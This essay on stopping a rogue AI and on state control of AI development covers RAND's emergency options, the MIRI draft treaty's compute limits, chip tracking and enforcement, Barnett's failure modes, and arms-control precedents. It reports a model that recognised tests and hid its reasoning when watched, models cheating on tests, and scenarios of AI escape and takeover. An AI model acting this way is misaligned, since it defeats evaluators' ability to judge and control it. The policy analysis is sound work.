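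In the contest model, a four-month lead is worth little if defenders need more than four months to install the defenses it gives them. An AI model that helps the defender is also just as useful to the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs two simulated attacks on computer networks. Techzine reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish. The simulations tested its ability to attack, but they didn't test how it would do against a network defended by another copy of itself.

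So far, slow repairs have not led to disaster. VulnCheck linked 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. He thinks AI will change some of the reasons for that more than others. The record is reassuring about past attackers, but a hostile AI could work on thousands of unrepaired flaws at once.

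### Fighting an AI that has already spread

If a hostile AI gets past these defences and copies itself around the world, the remaining options are drastic. Michael Vermeer assessed some of them for the research organization RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed an extreme case in which the AI can survive without human maintenance and is an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. He asked what the United States could do by itself, at short notice, with worldwide effect.

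| Option | Verdict | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to burn out electronics | Probably not viable | Ruined power grids and communications, risk of nuclear war |
| Withdrawing the routes that carry internet traffic | Very hard, would contain the AI at best | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure |
| Shutting down the internet's address system | More feasible, but a capable AI could get around it | The same, since people depend on the system more than an AI would |
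| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | A complete cut is infeasible, a partial one would slow the AI | The same, with some regions possibly cut off entirely |
| "Digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up computing power | Speculative | May be impossible to remove afterwards |
| Hunter/killer AI that tracks the rogue down and erases it | Speculative, but relatively promising | May itself escape control |

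The explosions would send out electromagnetic pulses strong enough to damage unprotected devices. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than homes. Vermeer estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. These would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. And if the AI survived in shielded machines, people would have destroyed the equipment they needed to fight it.

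The internet has no off switch either. Twelve organizations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the root servers for the system that translates domain names into the numerical addresses computers use. Shutting down those servers would make most lookups fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Closing the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. None of these measures would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to do that without the internet.

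Hunter/killer AI is the nearest thing in the assessment to LeCun's police. It would break into infected computers as the rogue AI had done, then erase the rogue. Vermeer sees one real advantage for the hunter, which Barak also relies on. The hunter could have whole data centres, while the rogue would have to scrounge for computing power on stolen devices. But he suspects that a hunter restrained enough to stay under human control might be too restrained to win. If so, alignment would handicap the guardian in this fight, like the alignment tax in the contest model, and nobody knows by how much.

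The defenders would also have to know who was attacking them. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to *Infinite Potential*, identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' own records, but a government attacked by an unknown AI would probably have no such records and might blame a rival state.

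In an assessment he calls preliminary, Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so it is essential to avoid ever facing one. He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which could do far less harm if used early. But many of those data centres are in other countries, so using such measures in time would depend on governments having planned together before the crisis.

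## How states would stop dangerous AI development, and the case for it

Advocates of state control want governments not only to plan for an emergency but to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI, so that nobody has to track one down across the internet. People with a low opinion of governments can accept this case, because it depends only on the claims that the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company that caused it, that no developer can stop alone, and that only a state can make the others stop.

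Suppose a company with 5,000 employees is about to release an AI that has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected death toll is 80 million people, only 50 of whom are employees, yet the company keeps much of the profit. Governments often handle such problems by making companies pay for the damage they do, but nobody could sue after an extinction, and a company that killed ten million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families.

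So the rule has to apply before the harm. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls for liability for companies and criminal liability for executives. He also calls for licences that would require a developer to guarantee that a system is controllable before building it and again before releasing it.

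Developers sometimes hold back, but competition pushes them to keep going. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after its model Astra proved extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers reported that they could not judge the model's safety, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. Rodriguez argues that a company that waits gives its rivals more time to attract customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

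A country that stopped alone would have the same problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

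Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, concludes that governments would have to stop companies from building AGI and agree with each other not to build it themselves. Companies could make a pact, but it wouldn't bind those that refused to sign or were founded later. A state, by contrast, can refuse a licence, seize equipment and imprison people.

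### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom made a more general case for this kind of power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white or grey, meaning their effects were good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but he attributed this to luck, and people can't un-invent a technology once they have discovered it.

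Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. If physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, a tiny fraction of the population could have destroyed one city after another.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the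 world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom doubted that people could generally prevent dangerous inventions or change everyone's motives, which left extremely effective policing and global governance as remedies. To illustrate such policing, he imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert an officer if someone seemed to be making a weapon.

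He did not endorse building it. He said the hypothesis might be true and argued only that, if so, it would give people one reason to want such powers, which other reasons might outweigh. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everyone's life. Global governance could end useful competition between states and give the world a single point of failure.

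States can control AI without the most intrusive surveillance as long as superhuman AI requires enormous data centres, because inspectors can watch a few thousand buildings instead of eight billion people. If individuals could ever build it with easily available equipment, preventing it would require something close to constant surveillance of everyone.

### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, no matter who built it. If they are right, a government gains nothing by building it first, and has as much reason to stop its own companies as to stop its rival's.

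Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its weights or edit the weights to install a particular goal. They also say developers can't yet solve much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules or stopping a model from cheating on tests. The harder problems, they expect, will probably appear only in AIs so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

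This is a good argument that success is far from guaranteed, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain. A halt could still be justified without that certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all of them were guessing. Still, no other industry would get permission to build if over a third of its experts answered that way.

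Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call in late 2025 to ban the development of superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

### Bans and slowdowns

Calls for government action multiplied in 2026, but the proposals differ. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* distinguishes actions that slow the field in general from actions that halt a category of work until people can be confident it is safe. Such a halt would be permanent for any system that turned out to be inherently unsafe.

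Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Aguirre wants a narrower halt, covering the most dangerous capabilities and especially recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs. He wants countries to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements, which a large country could do without waiting for a treaty.

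In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can publicly report what a company is doing, but they can't make it stop. Coordination within the industry fails if one big developer stays out, so the plan depends mostly on cooperation between countries.

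Within two weeks, that step looked difficult. Aguirre's institute reported that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, had declared that people must keep control of AI. But the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Christiano gave the most alarming forecast in his Hinton Lectures that November, saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AIs would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would have no more chance than an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, but expected it to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He said that no model or set of past cases supports a number, and that somebody else might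 say 10% or 90%.

According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel reported that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. This is easy to confuse with the coin-flip estimate from the same month, but it describes what AIs could do, whether or not they tried.

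Christiano would start with transparency and shared safety standards, then move to international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. If a company builds a very powerful AI and then delays its release for safety, someone may steal the weights or the methods and benefit from the delay. He would therefore pause progress on the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.

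Safety methods may take a long time to catch up. Christiano directs the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a method in case today's methods fail. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he puts the new method's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He also sees no evidence that AI progress will slow by itself within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

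In the short run, Christiano's slowdown and a ban would stop much of the same work. But a ban forbids anyone to build a system until somebody shows that it is safe, while an ordinary slowdown lets developers go ahead unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. If testers can't tell whether a system is safe, as happened with Astra, a ban blocks it and a slowdown only delays it. A slowdown also needs someone to choose the speed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would give that choice to a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

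### Why the limits apply to training

Most plans for state control concentrate on training because, by Barnett's figures, it takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model and only a few to run it. A model processes trillions of words during training, but produces perhaps a few hundred when it answers a question.

Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in under three hours. A training run 500 times as large would take the same data centre about two months.

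A data center with hundreds of thousands of H100 chips is hard to hide. Each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so the site draws as much as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat.

States have little chance of stopping a dangerous AI system after training, because anyone with a copy of the weights and a few chips can run it in an ordinary room. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to halt development before anyone trains such a system. If one already existed, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require much closer monitoring of what everyone does with their computers.

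They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That assumption no longer holds up well. Rodriguez writes that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, so inspectors would have to pay more attention to the work existing models do.

### The MIRI agreement

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule. In November 2025 researchers at the institute he founded published a draft agreement containing fifteen articles of such rules. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and could admit more members. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and update the technical limits, and either country could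 veto its decisions. In an emergency the body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. These limits are low enough that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could go on using existing models above the threshold, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train one further.

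Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest sites:

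| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the banned 10^24 operations | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For all but the biggest sites, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run. The treaty text allows only 120 days for every cluster above the limit. The two-year schedule looks more realistic, because Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

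New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs, and two or three firms make most of the specialized memory that AI chips use. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement could normally buy neither the chips nor the equipment to make them.

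Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's claims. They could also connect chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would allow people to run a model but not train a large one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its operators would have to switch the chips off.

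The most controversial articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, the low end of Barnett's range. At that rate, a model that now requires a banned run of 10^24 operations would need 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single discovery can reduce computation faster than that. One study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

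The coalition would therefore forbid or monitor work on better training methods for general AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow applications would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. This is feasible if they only need to monitor the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but much less so if they must monitor the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. A few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be hardest to catch.

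### Inspection and enforcement

A country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues compensate for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the Technical Body learns. They also rely heavily on whistleblowers, who would get asylum for themselves and their families.

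Members would normally respond first with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans against a country that refuses to stop, even if it never signed the agreement. If those failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, say what would make it end the attack, and take no territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain a possible target.

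This resembles the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect anyway, with inspections added so that states attack less often by mistake. But the voting rules make it easier to start an attack than an inspection. Either of the two leading powers can block an inspection, while any single member can launch an attack and face the Council's judgement afterwards. The unilateralist's curse implies that such a system will inspect too little and attack too readily. It would be safer to let any member start an inspection and either leading power block an attack, although neither power would easily give up its veto over inspections.

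The agreement has no end date. Members might lift it once alignment research had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a closely monitored international project was ready to proceed.

### A gradual start

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign, so they sketch a path in six stages. They call it a possible scenario, not a recommendation:

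1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year, and warn each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
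5. Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. People build superintelligence safely.

Arms control has usually developed in stages like these, and the early stages would be useful even if the later ones never followed. But the gradual path takes time. If the first three stages took three years and algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, then by the time the ban began, a developer could reach the same capability with 1/27 of the computation. Governments could reduce this problem by restricting the most dangerous research early, which is roughly what Christiano's pause would do.

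### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI and America's technological lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. It would also create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since officials would control the data centres and monitor researchers.

The benefits lost during a halt could be large enough to decide whether it is worthwhile. Suppose more advanced AI would save ten million lives a year through better medicine. A 20-year halt would then mean 200 million deaths that AI could have prevented, equal to 2.5% of the people now alive. If we count only those people, the halt is worth it when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. It could easily do so if the chance of extinction without a halt is 10%, but a reduction that large is impossible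 if the chance is only 1%. The case for a halt is much stronger if we also count future generations. The loss would also be smaller if, as Rodriguez argues, today's models could still transform medicine and science.

The agreement would be demanding partly because it might have to last a long time. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take. They reject the idea that early AIs could do the research quickly, because an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and one strong enough to solve it may be dangerous.

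The draft agreement lets states keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A government that threw out the inspectors could therefore start training new AI the same day, so the agreement depends on other countries noticing and acting within weeks. If states instead destroyed every AI chip and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild.

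They respond to the concern about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody could remove them. A halt would give countries time to create institutions first. This comparison is fair if the only alternative to a halt is an unrestricted race. It is less persuasive against a lighter scheme that gave officials fewer powers. Governments can also abuse a monitoring system for reasons unrelated to AI.

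### Aguirre's alternative

Aguirre separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. The prohibition would mainly cover runaway development towards superintelligence. It would have to be international, since a developer could escape a local ban by moving. Countries could manage other powerful general AI mostly through their own laws and institutions.

Like the MIRI researchers, he would start with the hardware. He compares it to enriched uranium because it is scarce, expensive and hard to make. But he would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Many phones already accept only approved software and become useless when stolen, and AI chips could use similar locks. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or run below a set speed. It could also stop after a fixed amount of work unless a regulator renewed its licence.

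These controls would apply to running AI as well as training it, which is an advantage now that finished models can help with research. They would also require fewer inspectors inside foreign data centres. But an AI chip would have to resist the government that owns it and can take it apart in a laboratory, which is harder than protecting a phone from a thief. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips could do so. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop good protection against states that would face serious consequences if caught, and longer before enough secure chips were in use. Until then, they would rely on inspectors or have the chips switched off.

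Whoever issues the chip licences would also have a great deal of power, because they could shut down another country's AI by not renewing its licences. Scher and colleagues suggest that each renewal could require approval from several countries. No single government could then secretly keep its own chips running, but any of the approving governments could still shut down everyone else's by withholding approval.

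## How state control could fail technically and diplomatically

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement that lets foreign officials switch off their computers. They may also sign one too late to enforce it. Barnett examines this second danger, listing fifteen things that could leave governments unable to stop AI development even if they became convinced it was too dangerous. He sorts these into four groups and rates how hard each would be to undo.

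| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners fool the monitoring of their chips | States lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spreads across many small sites, or restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving, or new methods make large training runs unnecessary |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without people |
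| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI, or the balance between countries changes | |

A government that turns inspectors away in 2027 can admit them in 2029, but by then somebody may have trained a model that no treaty can get rid of. The ratings are Barnett's own judgement and aren't entirely consistent. He rates lost chips as difficult to recover but also writes that their wide spread might be effectively irreversible.

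Barnett, who helped write the MIRI agreement, judges failure against that kind of scheme. He grants that much of the monitoring matters less to a government willing to accept more risk and rely on liability law or companies' own safety reports.

### Chips that nobody can track

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors could find most of it. But even a small untracked share can be a lot of chips. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors tracked 99% of them, the other 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough to train a leading model if somebody could gather them or make them work together. If the world's stock grew to a hundred million, inspectors would have to track 99.9% to keep the untracked number the same.

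Smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and armies may refuse to register the ones in secret facilities. Even a state that hides nothing will find it hard to convince its rivals of that without letting them into its military bases. Rivals could resolve some of their doubts by checking satellite images, power lines and suppliers' paperwork.

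New chips are easier to track as long as few factories can make them. Barnett thinks a simpler way to make AI chips is unlikely to emerge in the near term, since new chipmaking processes have usually taken decades to mature.

He rates the failure of chip monitoring as reversible because states could still show each other everything their chips are doing or, as a last resort, switch the chips off. But switching them off would also cut off the AI that hospitals and businesses were using.

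### When the training limit stops working

The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today, a group working in secret with 16 would need 6,250 times as many. But algorithms are improving, and if nothing else changes, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years at the low end of Barnett's range, a 3-fold gain each year, and after about two years at the high end, a 60-fold gain.

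Faster chips wouldn't help the group, because the limit is on computing power, not the number of chips. Training for a year instead of two months would help a little, because the group would need a sixth as many chips and, at the slower rate of progress, would finish about ten months earlier. Joining forces with other groups would help far more. Developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites, and companies still publish their methods. A hundred sites of 16 chips each, working together without loss of efficiency, would have a gap of only 62.5.

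| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time to close the gap, one site | Time to close the gap, 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 48 years | 23 years |
| 1.5-fold | 22 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 8 years | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2 years | 1 year |

These figures may be too pessimistic. Real sites would lose some efficiency by communicating over the internet, and some improvements may help only in very large training runs. The group also has to learn about the better algorithms, which is harder if researchers don't publish them.

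Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters. Cutting it from 16 chips to 4 would gain them about 15 months at the 3-fold rate but only four months at the 60-fold rate, and officials would have to watch many more people. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic that training across many sites would produce, though a skilled group might disguise it.

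A model can also become more capable after training if its owner lets it run longer on each problem. If that made a permitted model dangerous, a limit on training would not prevent the danger. But running the model that long might still require a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching.

### Why the limits have to cover research

The gap would last 50 years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 19% a year, which no rule about chips can guarantee. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

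The interviews and tracking in the MIRI agreement would miss researchers who moved to countries that don't cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its secret laboratories too. But few people can advance the most capable models, so rivals might notice if several of these researchers suddenly disappeared into a government programme.

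AI that can do research takes away that advantage, because a secret programme would no longer need to recruit people whose absence others would notice. Suppose restrictions cut the world's research effort to a tenth, and progress slows in proportion. At today's slower estimate of progress, the gap for a 16-chip site would last about 80 years. If AIs running in hidden facilities restored the effort to half its original level, the gap would last about 16 years.

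Those AIs would still need chips to test their ideas, so controlling hardware would slow them down. But each discovery would let the hidden facility do more with the chips it has. This is why Barnett wants governments to act before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, even if that AI could never hurt anyone by itself.

### A model that already exists

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. Under that definition, the world could pass the point of no return while the most advanced AI still looked like a useful laboratory assistant.

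If a government discovers that one of its companies has trained such a model and orders the company to delete it, the government can't prove to anyone else that the company obeyed, even if it did. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save earlier versions.

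Even perfect training records wouldn't prove that every copy of a model had been deleted. Somebody might have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, and the company's own staff could do this more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium left over from a dismantled nuclear warhead, but a deleted file leaves them nothing to examine. Rivals who suspect that a copy survives have a reason to build or keep a dangerous model of their own.

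States would then have to control who runs AI, and the agreement's limit on small clusters is far too loose for that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes, slightly more than the largest free models need for their weights. Anyone with a copy of a dangerous model of similar size could probably run it on a cluster that nobody inspects.

At a minimum, Barnett would have inspectors monitor everything the developer runs and watch for attempts to take the model's weights out, although a copy might already be elsewhere by the time they arrived. If only a few people had a copy, the police might stop it from spreading further, but they would have practically no chance once thousands had downloaded it.

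### When governments lose the will

As armies, companies and households come to rely on AI, halting its development becomes more painful, and investors who have paid for new data centres will expect progress to continue. Letting people keep using existing models would make a halt easier to accept. AI companies will probably lobby against one anyway, and Barnett cites a documented case of one apparently paying for an AI-written news site that attacked its critics. He considers company influence reversible, which seems optimistic if the companies also own the most persuasive AIs.

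He is fairly hopeful about enforcement because he thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish other countries' developers too. That is plausible for sanctions but much less plausible for an attack on a nuclear power, because a president can consider AI extremely dangerous and still think a nuclear war would be worse.

War between the United States and China would make talks impossible and give both sides a stronger reason to build powerful AI. Coordination would also become harder if more countries became leaders in AI, or if fewer countries followed Washington or Beijing.

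Governments will get no clear warning that their time is running out, because nobody knows how many missing chips are too many, and nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until somebody trains it. Barnett therefore recommends early steps short of a halt. Governments would put location trackers in new chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and require companies to report new capabilities and incidents. Not knowing the deadline is a reasonable argument for modest steps like these, which are much less disruptive than a halt, though the same argument could be used to justify almost anything.

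### How earlier arms control fared

Barnett sees an encouraging precedent in START, the series of treaties that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other. Inspectors can count chips as they counted missiles, but chips can do more as algorithms improve, while a missile counted in 1991 was no more powerful in 2001. If algorithms improve 3-fold each year, then after ten years each chip can do work that would once have needed about 59,000.

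The first plan to control nuclear weapons, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, was more ambitious than START. Written for the US State Department, it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could keep watch over competing national programmes. If only the authority were allowed to do dangerous work, any plant of this kind outside its control would be a violation in itself. The MIRI agreement treats unregistered chip clusters the same way.

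Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries never agreed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up traces of the explosion five days later.

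Aguirre compares AI chips to uranium, and a country with a lead in AI would face the same argument over who gives something up first. The prospects are better now in one respect, because the leader has less to lose. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, whereas the MIRI researchers put China about six months behind the United States in AI. But the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two thirds every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. Training an AI also doesn't release radioactive dust that other countries can detect, as a nuclear test does.

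The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a state can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons but gave nobody the power to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether that was true.

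The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the programme's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later said he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969 but couldn't convince its rival that it had. A state that had deleted a dangerous AI model would likewise be unable to convince its rivals.

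This is probably the closest precedent for a ban on AI research, since both kinds of work can be hidden in a small laboratory and use skills that also have peaceful uses. It supports the MIRI plan to protect whistleblowers. It is a poor guide to large training runs, because a large data centre is much easier to spot than a laboratory.

Iraq violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite inspections. It had joined the treaty in 1969, but inspectors checked only the material and facilities it declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors regularly visited. They discovered the scale of the effort only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them go almost anywhere. Some of the equipment used a method from the 1940s that few people had expected anyone to revive. In 1997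 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

A registered data centre could hide forbidden training in much the same way, and inspectors trained to look for large clusters of AI chips might miss a project that used something else. The MIRI agreement reflects Iraq's example by allowing surprise inspections of undeclared sites. But Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war, and nobody can impose those terms on the United States or China.

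The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, is the best-known success. It phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and their use has fallen by about 99%. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Few companies made the chemicals, the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

Someone violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11, and emissions of the chemical rose after 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019, by which time emissions had dropped again. The supply of AI chips is concentrated, as the supply of CFCs was, and governments could restrict trade in chips as the protocol did with CFCs. But manufacturers could replace CFCs and keep selling refrigerators, while no safe substitute offers what investors hope to get from superintelligence.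 Violating the protocol also releases a gas that monitoring stations can measure, and several years of violations did limited damage.

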